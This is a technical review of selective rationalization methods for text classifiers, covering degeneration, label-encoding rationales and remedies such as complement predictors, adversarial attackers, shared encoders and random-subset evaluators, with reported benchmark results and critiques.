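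DR also recovered from the poor starting point that A2R could not overcome. After 20 passes on the opening sentence, DR reached an F1 of 76.8% for smell and 61.0% for palate, compared with 46.3% and 0.6% for A2R. The comparison is not exact, because Yu and colleagues selected whole sentences in their beer experiments and DR selects words. We would not have predicted this recovery from the table of losses for the colour and aroma sentences, because a slow predictor that is first fitted to the wrong sentence should keep favouring it for longer. A slower predictor also departs from the mutual information argument, which assumes that the predictor is fully trained on the current rationales. There is therefore good evidence that unequal learning rates help, but the explanation of why they help is less complete.

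### Why pretrained models did worse

RNP can select worse words with BERT than with a small recurrent network, even though BERT usually classifies text better. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 48.8% for RNP on beer appearance with recurrent networks and 20.0% with BERT, both at a selection rate of about 10%.

The size of the drop from recurrent networks to BERT is uncertain. The recurrent figure was measured for this comparison, but the BERT figure was copied from another paper. The work on unequal learning rates quotes a larger drop, from 72.3% to 14.7%, with both figures from the same earlier paper. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan and Yu, 2025) quotes figures that show no drop, 23.6% with recurrent networks and 25.2% with BERT, taken from two different papers. Those figures are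 for beer reviews in which the ratings of different aspects are strongly correlated, and RNP does badly on them even without BERT.

For smell, Yuan and Yu report that RNP's F1 rose from 41.8% to 44.9% when the recurrent networks had three layers instead of one, but was only 32.0% with BERT, so more capacity alone does not explain the problem. They attribute it to how a *transformer*, the type of network behind BERT, processes text. In every layer, each word's vector takes in information from all the other words. By their account, the vectors in a text become so alike after many layers that the generator has trouble distinguishing evidence from filler.

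To check this, Yuan and Yu measured how much the word vectors within a hotel review vary by summing the variance over all dimensions. In BERT and two similar models, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, the total was much smaller in the final layer than in the others. The generator normally selects words using the vectors from that layer. A strong predictor adds to the difficulty because it can learn to predict the right label from badly chosen words.

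Their method, PLMR, divides a single pretrained model between the two tasks. Of BERT's twelve layers, the first seven select the rationale and the last five make the prediction. The selection happens in stages:

1. Five ordinary layers read the full text.
2. The sixth layer marks some words as irrelevant and sets their vectors to zero, which stops them from adding information to the others.
3. The seventh layer removes more words, and those that remain form the rationale.

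Each of the two removal steps has its own target share and fragmentation penalty. According to the paper's formulas, the predictor then receives the selected words of the original text, not the vectors that the generator computed for them. Those vectors contain information from unselected words, so passing them on would break the guarantee that the predictor uses only the rationale.

During training, the predictor also learns to classify from the generator's representation of the full text. A further term penalises rationales that give a higher prediction loss than the full text does. At test time, the predictor uses only the rationale.

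At a selection rate of 10%, PLMR had an F1 of 56.8% for beer appearance, 64.0% for smell and 50.2% for palate, compared with 25.2%, 32.0% and 29.7% for RNP with BERT. Most of the gain came from the new way of selecting words, since F1 was still 55.0%, 59.5% and 47.1% without the two full-text terms. In a separate comparison with recurrent methods, PLMR reached 70.0% for appearance at nearly the same selection rate, so its scores depend considerably on the experimental setup.

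In PLMR, a layer used for selection can't also be used for prediction, so both parts are shallower than the full model. F1 for smell was highest with seven selection layers and fell with more or fewer. Yuan and Yu also tested models with 24 layers, using 13 for selection and removing words in three of those 13. These models did about as well as BERT.

Similar word vectors are probably only part of the explanation, and the way the two networks adapt to each other must matter too. With BERT, and without changing how its layers are used, DR reached an F1 of 85.0% for appearance, slightly more than its 84.5% with recurrent networks. With ELECTRA, it reached 87.2% for appearance, 75.7% for smell and 60.8% for palate. If similar vectors were enough to prevent good selection, slowing the predictor should not have helped this much. Yuan and Yu do not compare PLMR with DR, and the two studies use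 different versions of the beer data, so it is unclear which works better with a pretrained model.

### Training the parts separately

FRESH, the method that Jain and colleagues proposed in 2020, removes the circular dependence altogether. It trains the parts one after another:

1. A first classifier learns to predict labels from full texts.
2. A scoring method rates how important each word was to that classifier.
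3. A simple rule turns the scores into a rationale, by keeping either the highest-scoring words or the unbroken span with the highest total score.
4. A second classifier learns to predict labels from these rationales alone.

Jain and colleagues tried two ways of scoring words. One uses the gradient of the first classifier's output with respect to each word. The other uses the attention each word receives in BERT's second-to-last layer from the classification position, whose final vector the classifier uses for its prediction. A separate network can also learn to imitate the resulting selections. This did not improve results, but the network can also learn from rationales marked by people, which helped a little on Evidence Inference but not on MultiRC.

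Neither kind of score has to explain the first classifier faithfully, because the second classifier makes the final prediction and receives only the selected words. The two classifiers also cannot interlock, because the second has no influence on the selection.

The table compares F1 for the predicted labels, using the best version of each method. The ranges in brackets cover five random seeds.

| Dataset | Words kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues' method | FRESH |
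|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 (0.45–0.56) | 0.68 (0.59–0.73) |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.67 (0.66–0.67) |

FRESH is usually more stable and loses little compared with the full text, except on the short film-review sentences. The comparison favours it somewhat, because it had four versions to choose from and the older method had two. If FRESH used attention scores and separate words on every dataset, it would still be well ahead on three but one point behind on news topics and MultiRC.

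Jain and colleagues also asked people to guess the label from the selected words, using 100 texts from each of two datasets. With unbroken rationales from film reviews, people were right 92% of the time for FRESH and 88% for the older method. Randomly chosen spans of the same length gave 84%, so this dataset is an easy test. On MultiRC, people were right 69% of the time for FRESH, 57% for the older method and 65% for random spans.

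If the scores miss an important phrase, separate training provides no way to correct the selection using the second classifier's errors, whereas joint training can. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that FRESH cannot shorten or extend a rationale after selecting it.

### A classifier that marks its own evidence

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* uses a single network, the rationalized transformer predictor (RTP). In one pass over the full text, RTP predicts the label and gives every word a mask value between 0 and 1 for each class. Its classifier trains on the unaltered text, so it cannot adapt to a poor selection of words.

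To train the mask, RTP creates two altered copies of the text, one with the words with low mask values faded out and the other with the words with high values faded out. The same network classifies both copies. The loss is low if the network still predicts the correct label from the first copy and gives that label a small probability on the second. RTP uses this loss to improve the mask, not to make the network better at classifying altered texts. Otherwise, the classifier could adapt to its own selections, and the circular dependence would return.

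RTP also has an unusual way of forming phrases. For each word i, the network outputs a strength wᵢ and a spread sᵢ. The mask value of word j is

mⱼ = σ(Σᵢ wᵢ · exp(−d²/sᵢ))

where d is the number of positions between words i and j. If "ruby" has a strength of 3 and a spread of 4, it adds 3 to its own total, 2.3 to the totals of its neighbours and 1.1 to those of words two positions away. Training encourages large spreads, so high mask values tend to form continuous passages.

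The paper tested RTP on film reviews and on INAS, a collection of 954 scientific titles and abstracts about invasive species, labelled with the hypotheses they address. It measured agreement with human marks by F1, with each method selecting as many words as people had marked.

| Method | Film reviews, label F1 | Film reviews, agreement | INAS, label F1 | INAS, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without rationales | 0.965 | – | 0.776 | – |
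| Generator and predictor | 0.930 | 0.508 | 0.753 | 0.270 |
| RTP | 0.975 | 0.544 | 0.777 | 0.416 |

The gain in agreement is much larger on INAS, where some abstracts have several labels. RTP can mark different words for each label, while the standard generator produces one rationale for the whole text. RTP also scored far higher on comprehensiveness, with 0.851 against 0.210 on film reviews, partly because its loss directly rewards removing the evidence from the rest of the text.

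RTP no longer predicts from the rationale alone, and this worsens its sufficiency scores on INAS. When the classifier received only the marked words, the probability of the correct label fell by 0.088 on average, while for the standard generator and predictor it rose by 0.052. RTP is therefore closer to a post-hoc explanation that the classifier learns to produce itself. Training also takes longer because RTP needs an extra pass over the altered texts and the mask learns more slowly than the classifier.

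### Learning from a teacher's rationales

*Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) keeps joint training but adds a teacher. Its method, REKD (rationale extraction with knowledge distillation), first trains a large generator and predictor in the usual way. A smaller pair, the student, then learns from the labels and from the teacher's selections and predictions. The student's loss is

α · L_own + (1 − α) · (λ · L_selection + τ² · L_prediction)

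L_own is the ordinary loss of joint training, including a penalty for missing the target length. L_selection is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's selection probabilities and the teacher's, summed over all words. L_prediction compares their predicted classes in the same way. Because the Gumbel-softmax temperature τ falls during training, the student first imitates soft choices and later firm ones. In the experiments, α was 0.3 and λ was 0.5.

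The selection term gives the student's generator a signal that does not pass through the student's predictor. Suppose that, ignoring the random noise, the teacher selects "ruby" with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.2. The divergence for that word is 1.15, and training lowers it by raising the student's probability, even if the student's predictor has not yet learned to use the word.

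The table shows accuracy on IMDB film reviews, with about 10% of the text selected. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Network | Full text | Rationale, without teacher | Rationale, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base (teacher) | 0.914 | 0.912 | – |
| BERT Small | 0.889 | 0.881 | 0.906 |
| BERT Mini | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.892 |

Both students became more accurate than the same networks given the full text. The paper suggests that the teacher's rationales contain predictive patterns that the small full-text classifiers had missed. This is plausible, but those classifiers were trained without a teacher. A fairer test would also train them to imitate a large full-text classifier.

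In experiments on images, where the generator selects small patches instead of words, the student benefited mainly from imitating the teacher's selections. On CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes, the smallest network had an accuracy of 0.797 without a teacher and 0.936 with full REKD. Imitating only the teacher's selections gave 0.930, but imitating only its predictions gave 0.650, which is worse than having no teacher. When the student learned from another network of its own size, accuracy rose only to 0.820, so most of the gain required a better teacher. Dropping the student's own joint training lowered accuracy by less than one point.

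These results measure accuracy, the paper's preferred metric, rather than agreement with human marks, so they don't show whether the students select words that people would recognise as reasons. BERT Base lost almost no accuracy on IMDB when it was limited to a tenth of the text, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement with human marks. For RNP with BERT on beer appearance, Yuan and Yu quote an accuracy of 91.5% and an F1 against those marks of only 25.2%.

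REKD also needs a good teacher, which must still be trained jointly without getting stuck. For each task, all the students learned from one selected run of the large model. The teacher and student must also divide the text into the same units. According to the paper, the teacher's guidance should make it harder for the student's two networks to develop a private code, in which the selection itself reveals the label. This holds only if the teacher has no such code, because a student that imitates its selections would learn the code too.

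## When the choice of words gives away the label

In the simplest case, the generator reveals the label through the position of the word it selects. Suppose it can tell from the whole review whether the rating is positive, and it selects the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then classify every review correctly from the position of the selected word. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* uses this construction to show that rationales can satisfy the 2016 objective without explaining anything.

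The single word meets every requirement of that objective because it is short and unbroken and predicts the label as well as the whole review does. With the penalties that Lei and colleagues used on the beer reviews, one word and at most two switches add 0.0015 to the objective. The six-word colour phrase in the ruby review adds 0.0030 and leaves a small prediction error, so the code gives a lower value than real evidence. But the selected word may be "poured" in one review and "again" in the next, and a reader learns nothing about the beer from either. We still know that the predictor used only that word, but the generator now does the actual classification, and nobody can inspect how it does so.

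This version of the code works only if the predictor can detect the positions of the selected words, as it can when zeros replace the unselected words. If the predictor receives only a shorter sequence of selected words, the generator can use the words themselves as signals. For example, it can select a full stop for positive and a comma for negative, since most reviews contain both.

### How much a mask can carry

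A generator that selects one word from an average beer review has 145 possible masks. Its choice can carry log₂ 145, or about 7.2 bits, which is more than the one bit needed for a two-way label.

Choosing 14 words from anywhere in the review, about a tenth of its length, can encode some 63 bits. If the words have to form one unbroken phrase, the phrase can start in 132 places, so the choice can still encode 7 bits. The penalties on length and fragmentation reduce how much information the choice of words can encode, but they leave far more than is needed to encode the label.

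Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that when a generator and a predictor are trained together, the best solution selects at most one word per text under three conditions: the text determines the label with certainty, there are no more classes than words, and the penalty rises with every selected word. This works because the generator can classify the text itself and encode the class in the selected word's position. If the label is uncertain, the mask can encode a probability instead. With 145 single-word masks, a generator could encode the chance of a positive rating in steps of 0.7 percentage points.

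These results describe the best solution for very flexible networks, which training may not find. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* says codes should be less common when the system predicts ratings on a scale, because such ratings provide finer feedback.

### Degeneration in beer reviews

This failure is called *degeneration*. The rationale encodes the label in trivial selections, such as punctuation or words in a certain position, and the predictor has learnt to decode it. Degeneration differs from interlocking, in which the two networks converge on weaker but genuine evidence.

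*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* tested the 2016 method for degeneration by training it on short passages about a beer's appearance, with penalties for selecting more than 20% of the words or more than three separate pieces. One negative passage complains of sediment and a "washed out yellow color", compares the beer to swamp water, and ends with "no head, no lacing" (lacing is the foam that sticks to the glass). The generator selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no". A positive passage praises "a huge tan head" and "thick lacing", but the generator selected only "dark-brown/black color".

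The paper's explanation is that most such passages begin with the colour, so the generator can use some colours to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full passages, which is consistent with a code that works on the training data but not on new reviews. The examples suggest such a code, but I don't think they prove it. "Really cloudy" is a real complaint, "no" is part of one, and drinkers may simply prefer some colours. The lower accuracy could also come from a generator that was just bad at selecting words.

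*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* gives a starker example, in which the 2016 method selected only a full stop from a review with a positive appearance rating. Liu and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, so it doesn't show how often this failure happens.

### A third network that reads the complement

When the generator uses the first-word code, nearly all the evidence stays in the complement. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* turns this into a remedy. It adds a third network, the *complement predictor*, which learns to predict the label from the unselected words, and it rewards the generator when this network does badly. (Carton, Mei and Resnick independently proposed a similar design in 2018, for finding personal attacks in social media posts.)

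The generator minimises

L_p + λ_g · max(0, L_p − L_c + h)

plus penalties for exceeding the budgets for words and switches. L_p is the predictor's cross-entropy, L_c is the complement predictor's cross-entropy, and λ_g is a weight. The margin h is the amount by which the complement predictor should do worse than the predictor. (The paper prints the cross-entropies with a minus sign, but the method only makes sense without it.)

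In an invented example with h = 0.3 and λ_g = 1, both predictors do well under the first-word code, with L_p = 0.05 and L_c = 0.10. The margin term is then 0.25 and the total is 0.30. If the generator selects the real evidence instead, L_p might be 0.20 and L_c might be 0.65, close to the 0.69 that results from guessing between two equally common labels. The gap is now larger than the margin, so the margin term is zero and the total is 0.20. The real evidence therefore gives the lower total, even though the predictor does slightly worse with it.

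The paper proves a theorem about this loss. A way of selecting words is a global optimum if it meets three conditions:

- Sufficiency: p(Y | Z) = p(Y | X)
- Comprehensiveness: H(Y | Zᶜ) ≥ H(Y | Z) + h
- Compactness: the rationale stays within the budgets for words and switches.

Here Zᶜ is the complement, and H measures the remaining uncertainty about the label. In the proof, sufficiency minimizes L_p, and the other two conditions make the remaining terms zero. Any other optimum must reach the same minimum in every term, so it must also meet all three conditions.

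The theorem assumes the same ideal predictors as the mutual information argument, and that a selection meeting all three conditions exists. If a reviewer praises the foam five times, a short rationale may leave too much evidence in the complement, and then the theorem doesn't apply. It also doesn't guarantee that training will reach the optimum. In the experiments, the generator was trained with REINFORCE on the two predictors' accuracies instead of their cross-entropies, to keep the rewards bounded.

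### Codes that leave nothing in the complement

Comprehensiveness rules out the first-word code but not every code. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a counterexample with three coin flips, which is easier to follow as a film review similar to one in their later experiment. The reviewer uses one adjective for their day and another for the film, then ends with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The ending determines which adjective applies to the film. Each adjective is positive half the time, each ending occurs half the time, and the label matches the adjective that applies to the film in 90% of reviews.

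Suppose the generator selects only the relevant adjective. The predictor can tell from its position which adjective it is, and predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, as often as it would from the full text. The complement contains the irrelevant adjective and the ending, which together give no information about the label. The selection is sufficient and compact, and because H(Y | Z) is 0.47 bits and H(Y | Zᶜ) is 1 bit, it also meets the comprehensiveness condition for any margin up to 0.53 bits.

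The generator uses the review's ending to decide what to select, but the rationale leaves the ending out. Of all reviews whose first adjective is positive, only 70% have a positive label. Of those where the generator selected that adjective, 90% do, and the extra 20 points come from the selection itself. Puli and colleagues prove that this selection also gets the best possible score from ROAR, an evaluation that removes the selected inputs and retrains a model on the rest.

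A generator could also select "pretty gross" together with the full stop next to it, and select full stops only in negative reviews. All three conditions can still hold because the rationale contains the evidence, but the predictor can identify negative reviews from the full stop instead of from "pretty gross".

### Telling the generator the label

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* uses an *introspective generator*, which receives the label predicted by a full-text classifier. The label sets the starting state of the generator's recurrent network. This is meant to help the generator, which would otherwise have to work out the label while also learning which words support it.

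An ordinary generator must learn to classify reviews before it can signal the class through a code. The introspective generator is given the class, so it only has to select, say, a comma for one class and a full stop for the other. The paper acknowledges that this makes degeneration worse and treats the complement predictor as essential to the design.

The table gives results for beer appearance with two classes. A classifier that read the full reviews reached 87.59%.

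| Method | Accuracy, 10% selected | Precision, 10% selected | Accuracy, 20% selected | Recall, 20% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 65.70% | 17.75% | 72.31% | 19.84% |
| Original | 82.05% | 86.14% | 83.88% | 79.98% |
| Original, with complement predictor | 83.45% | 86.54% | 84.25% | 85.16% |
| Introspective | 87.10% | 68.37% | 87.50% | 59.63% |
| Introspective, with complement predictor | 86.16% | 85.67% | 86.86% | 79.40% |

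The complement predictor restores almost all the precision that the introspective generator had lost, but lowers accuracy by about one point. For the original generator, it improves recall by five points but barely changes precision, which suggests that degeneration was not a large problem there. However, precision is a weak test for codes on this dataset, because a generator that signalled the label by selecting commas inside the right sentence would have perfect precision.

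Accuracy on the complement is a more direct test. A good rationale should give high accuracy and its complement low accuracy. The paper measured complement accuracy on passages about only appearance, with about eight words selected, and on a 19-class task of naming the relation between two marked words in a sentence. For methods without a complement predictor, it trained one afterwards.

| Method | Beer: rationale | Beer: complement | Relations: rationale | Relations: complement |
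|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything selected | 87.1% | 51.3% | 77.8% | 4.9% |
| Random selection | 74.3% | 83.1% | 51.8% | 64.9% |
| Original | 81.4% | 74.6% | 73.5% | 36.8% |
| Original, with complement predictor | 82.9% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 30.9% |
| Introspective | 87.0% | 85.8% | 75.2% | 56.6% |
| Introspective, with complement predictor | 85.3% | 73.6% | 76.2% | 29.1% |

On the beer reviews, the introspective generator's rationales and their complements (the words left out) both predict the label almost as accurately as the full text. The complements are even more informative than those left by random selection. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the generator encodes the label in its choice of words, because eight words of real evidence could hardly be so predictive if removing them made so little difference. With the complement predictor, the complement's accuracy falls to 73.6%,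 still far above the 51.3% for an empty complement. Either the evidence did not fit into eight words or the generator missed some of it.

The AskUbuntu questions were harder still. With 20% of each question selected, the original method's complement was better than its rationale at finding similar questions (a mean average precision of 47.84% against 43.64%). With the complement predictor added, the rationale did better than the complement, but only slightly (48.58% against 46.13%).

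The paper also tested the complements on people. Two evaluators read the beer passages with asterisks in place of the rationale, guessed whether the rating was positive, and then said whether they had enough information to judge. They had to guess first because people who are allowed to answer "unknown" tend to do so to save time.

| Words removed by | Guessed correctly | Said they lacked clues | Correct when they had clues |
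|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 63.5% | 43.5% | 69.0% |
| Introspective, with complement predictor | 58.0% | 54.0% | 66.3% |

Both differences in the first two columns favour the new method, which removed more of what people would use. But the study left out the introspective generator on its own, so it doesn't show how well people would have done with the complements of the method that degenerated most. People also did much worse than the complement predictor, which was right 73.6% of the time, so a network can evidently find clues in leftovers that look uninformative to a reader.

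Researchers have since questioned whether this solves the problem. Liu and colleagues observe that repairs that use a component with access to the full text can still fail, including FR, in which the generator and the predictor share an encoder. Their own method, A2I, trains an attacker to find meaningless patterns. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly that it is unclear what kind of interpretability, if any, these models provide.

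### An evaluator trained on random subsets

Jethani and colleagues look for codes without using the complement. Their evaluator, EVAL-X, is a separate network trained to predict the label from random parts of the input, with each word or pixel kept with probability 1/2. These masks don't depend on the input, so they carry no information about the label, and the network can learn only from the content of what remains. They then run EVAL-X on the generator's selections. If the predictor is accurate on them and EVAL-X is not, the predictor was probably inferring the label from the mask.

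Retraining a new model on the generator's selections would not work as a test, because the new model could learn the same code.

The clearest demonstration uses images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. L2X, the method from *Learning to Explain*, selected one pixel per image and still identified 96.0% of the digits. EVAL-X identified only 11.4% from the same pixels, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

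Jethani and colleagues also use random subsets as a remedy. In their method, REAL-X, the predictor trains on random masks, so it cannot learn a code from the generator's selections. The generator has to find selections that work for that predictor. BASE-X, a control, uses the same optimisation but trains the two networks together.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
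| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most useful because they differ mainly in how the predictor learns. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on chest X-rays. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, and BASE-X was next at 2.29.

None of these experiments used text. Flipping a fair coin for each word would keep about 72 words of a 145-word review and practically never 14 or fewer, so the evaluator would be trained on almost no inputs as short as a typical rationale. A perfect evaluator would handle every subset, but a real one might give a rationale a low score only because it was trained on so few inputs of that length. Varying the share of words kept during training would be a sensible precaution.

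### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues give a general definition of the phenomenon. Let v be a set of positions in the text, X_v the words at those positions, and E_v an indicator that is 1 if the generator selects exactly those positions. A rationale is *encoding* if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

p(Y | X_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ p(Y | X_v = a)

The right side is the probability of the label among all texts that have the words a at those positions. The left side is its probability among only those texts where the generator selected these words. In the film example, the two probabilities of a positive label are 90% and 70%. In the first-word code, half of the reviews that open with "poured" might be positive, but none of those where the generator selected that word.

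A generator's selection encodes the label only if the selected words leave some doubt about whether the generator would select them and if the selection adds information about the label. A generator that always selects the first word therefore doesn't encode the label, although its rationales are useless. Neither does one that chooses between words by a coin toss unrelated to the label.

The definition covers more than punctuation and position. In the review "my day was terrible, but the movie was not great", a generator may identify "not great" as the verdict on the film but select "terrible", because that word is generally a more reliable sign of a negative label. The highlighted word describes the reviewer's day but has the right sentiment, so a reader would have more trouble noticing the problem than if a comma were highlighted.

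Jethani and colleagues had already described rationales that omit the input that determines which other inputs matter. In their example, if a patient with chest pain has an abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, a heart scan is the relevant evidence about the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more relevant. An explanation that shows only the scan leaves out the troponin level that made the scan relevant.

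### What the tests detect

Puli and colleagues prove that only selections free of encoding can reach the highest possible EVAL-X score. But reaching that score may require more words than the length limit allows, and under a limit a code can score higher than a selection that encodes nothing. The score is the average log-probability of the label, so higher is better. In the film example with one selected item, the code, which selects the relevant adjective, scores −0.44. Always selecting the first adjective, which encodes nothing, scores −0.61, and always selecting the ending scores −0.69.

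REAL-X has the same weakness. When Puli and colleagues restricted it to one input in a simulation of this kind, it made the concealing choice in at least 80% of cases. In earlier synthetic tests by Jethani and colleagues, REAL-X could select several inputs and always included the deciding one, while jointly trained methods included it only 24% to 62% of the time. Training the predictor on random subsets therefore prevents arbitrary codes, but a tight length limit can still keep the deciding input out of the rationale.

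Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues found that highlights that only encode the label can still score well under EVAL-X on film reviews (*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, 2023).

To close the gap, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · φ

Here φ is the average mutual information between the label and the indicator E_v, given the selected words. It is zero exactly when the rationale does not encode. For the relevant adjective in the film example, φ is about 0.10, so with α = 20, the value used in the experiments, the score falls from −0.44 to about −2.5. With two equally common labels, a selection that does not encode scores at least −0.69, so any selection that scores lower must encode.

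A large enough α provably ranks any given selection without encoding above any given selection with it. The required α depends on the code, and a code that leaks very little needs a very large one. Since φ is estimated with trained networks, a large α also magnifies estimation errors and can give a low score to a selection without encoding.

Puli and colleagues then applied STRIPE-X to Llama 3, a language model, using film reviews with the two endings. They asked the model for the sentiment and for every word it had relied on. On its five most common kinds of selection, the score was −2.78. One review called the day "resplendent" and the film "hollow". The model selected only "hollow" when the review ended with "that is it", and only "resplendent" when the ending reversed the adjectives. In more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the ending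 that determined which adjective applied.

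## Stopping the predictor from learning meaningless patterns

The generator can use a full stop to signal a positive rating only if the predictor has learned to associate the two. The complement predictor discourages such arbitrary codes by training the generator not to leave evidence for the rating among the unselected words. Other methods change what the predictor learns, or add another model that cannot learn the code, so that the generator gains little by selecting a full stop.

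In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues tested how easily a predictor learns from meaningless words. They trained a generator on beer reviews using only the penalties on selection rate and fragmentation, with a target rate of 10%. Its selections were arbitrary because the training didn't use the labels. A predictor trained on these words to predict the smell rating reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to a classifier trained on the full text. But the full-text classifier was only about 58% accurate when given the same selected words. Liu and colleagues conclude that the words contain little sentiment and that the predictor had learned patterns unrelated to the rating.

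### A correlation created by the selection

Their explanation is that a particular generator can create a correlation that the data do not contain. Suppose there are 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, all containing full stops, so the presence of a full stop doesn't help predict the rating. If the generator happens to select a full stop in 600 of the positive reviews and 400 of the negative ones, 60% of the full stops that reach the predictor come from positive reviews. The predictor learns from P(Y | Z, g), where g is the generator, rather than from P(Y | Z). Puli and colleagues define encoding by the same kind of difference between conditional distributions.

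Joint training can then widen the gap between how often the generator selects full stops in positive and negative reviews. Once the predictor treats a full stop as evidence for "positive", selecting one lowers the loss in positive reviews and raises it in negative ones, so the generator learns to select full stops mainly in positive reviews.

The experiment supports only part of this account, because the 95% accuracy did not carry over to the validation reviews. A correlation between the selection and the label would also help on new reviews, as long as the generator kept selecting words in the same way. Memorisation is a simpler explanation, since the training set has about 30,000 reviews and 14 words are often enough to tell one review from all the others. The 58% may also understate how much sentiment the words contain, because the full-text classifier had never trained on fragments.

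The result still matters for joint training because it shows that a predictor can reach a low training loss on almost any selection, and the generator learns only from that loss.

### An attacker that looks for codes

A2I, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, adds an *attacker*. This third network reads the whole review and selects words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review. The predictor then learns to answer at chance on whatever the attacker selects. With two classes, the losses are

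attacker: CE(1 − Y, pred(Z_A))

generator: CE(Y, pred(Z)) + penalties

predictor: CE(Y, pred(Z)) + CE([0.5, 0.5], pred(Z_A))

CE(target, output) is the cross-entropy, and Z_A is the attacker's selection. Training alternates between the attacker and the other two networks. The attacker's objective penalizes long selections but not fragmented ones, because meaningless patterns are often scattered.

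An obvious worry is a review that contains both praise and blame. The attacker could select real praise from a negative review, and the predictor would then learn to treat praise as neutral. Liu and colleagues show that this does not cancel the evidence, provided that praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews that contain a certain kind of praise, and P₂ the share of negative reviews that do. If the generator selects the praise in the positive reviews and the attacker selects it in the negative ones, the predictor's probability of "positive" settles at

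1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

If all positive reviews and 20% of negative ones contain the praise, this is 92%. In the worst case, with P₁ = P₂, it is 75%. The attack often even helps. For example, if a reviewer likes the beer's appearance but not its taste, the attacker selects the complaint about taste, and the predictor learns to ignore taste when judging appearance.

The same formula applies to a full stop, which appears in nearly every review of both classes. As long as the generator selects full stops in positive reviews, the predictor settles at 75% positive for them rather than 50%. A full stop therefore still signals the positive class, but its cross-entropy is 0.29, compared with 0.09 for the praise in the example, so the generator does better by selecting real evidence. Once it stops selecting full stops, the predictor sees them only in the attacker's examples, and its answer moves towards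 50%.

To check whether this happens, Liu and colleagues measured how often the attacker flipped the prediction. The attacker succeeded very often against RNP on all three beer aspects. Its success rate stayed around 50% with A2I, as expected if the predictor was guessing. This is good evidence that A2I makes the predictor harder to mislead, but weaker evidence that RNP had learned meaningless patterns, because an attacker can also flip the prediction with real praise for a different aspect of the beer.

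The table shows how well each method's selection matches the words people marked, measured by F1, with about 10% of the words selected. FR is an earlier method in which the two networks share an encoder.

| Dataset | RNP | RNP with A2I | FR | FR with A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8% | 57.8% | 50.8% | 57.7% |
| Beer, smell | 63.7% | 66.6% | 64.2% | 66.9% |
| Beer, palate | 58.7% | 62.0% | 60.2% | 62.6% |
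| Hotel, location | 47.1% | 51.7% | 57.1% | 57.3% |
| Hotel, service | 33.5% | 47.1% | 44.8% | 47.7% |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6% | 36.4% | 38.7% | 39.4% |

A2I also raised F1 on the beer reviews at selection rates of 20% and 30%, for both RNP and FR. But all the text results come from a single random seed. Liu and colleagues argue that the number of settings they tested makes up for this. The consistent direction of the results is some evidence that A2I helps, but the runs are not independent, because they share a seed and many of the same test reviews. Individual gains of two or three points could easily be chance, since RNP's F1 for smell varied far more than that between seeds in the same group's tests of N2R. Liu and colleagues used five seeds on two graph datasets, where the generator selects nodes instead of words. F1 rose from 36.4% to 40.0% on one and from 43.2% to 44.6% on the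 other, but RNP's standard deviation was larger than the gain in both cases.

### One encoder for both networks

*FR*, short for folded rationalization (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), prevents the predictor from specialising and adds no network. The generator and the predictor share one encoder, the recurrent network that turns words into vectors. The encoder first reads the whole review, and a linear layer converts each word's vector into a selection probability. The same encoder then reads only the selected words, and a second linear layer predicts the label.

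Sharing an encoder between the generator and predictor might help partly because it keeps the two networks learning at the same speed, without any tuning. DR instead slows the predictor, which otherwise adapts to poor selections before the generator can improve them. The shared encoder also has to represent full reviews well enough for the generator to select from them, which should make it harder to fit the encoder to odd fragments.

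Liu and colleagues also give a theorem about uninformative words, which they define as words that leave the label's probability unchanged when added to any part of the text. According to the theorem, the predictor at the optimum gives the same output for every rationale that consists only of such words. A hyphen and a comma would then lead to the same prediction, so they could not serve as a code for the label.

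I don't think the proof establishes this. It moves from the claim that an uninformative word doesn't change the mask on the other words to the conclusion that it doesn't change their vectors either. But the linear layer reduces each vector to a single score, so the vectors can change while the mask stays the same. Even if the theorem were true, it would not cover codes made of informative words, such as selecting "terrible" from a remark about the reviewer's day to signal a negative film review.

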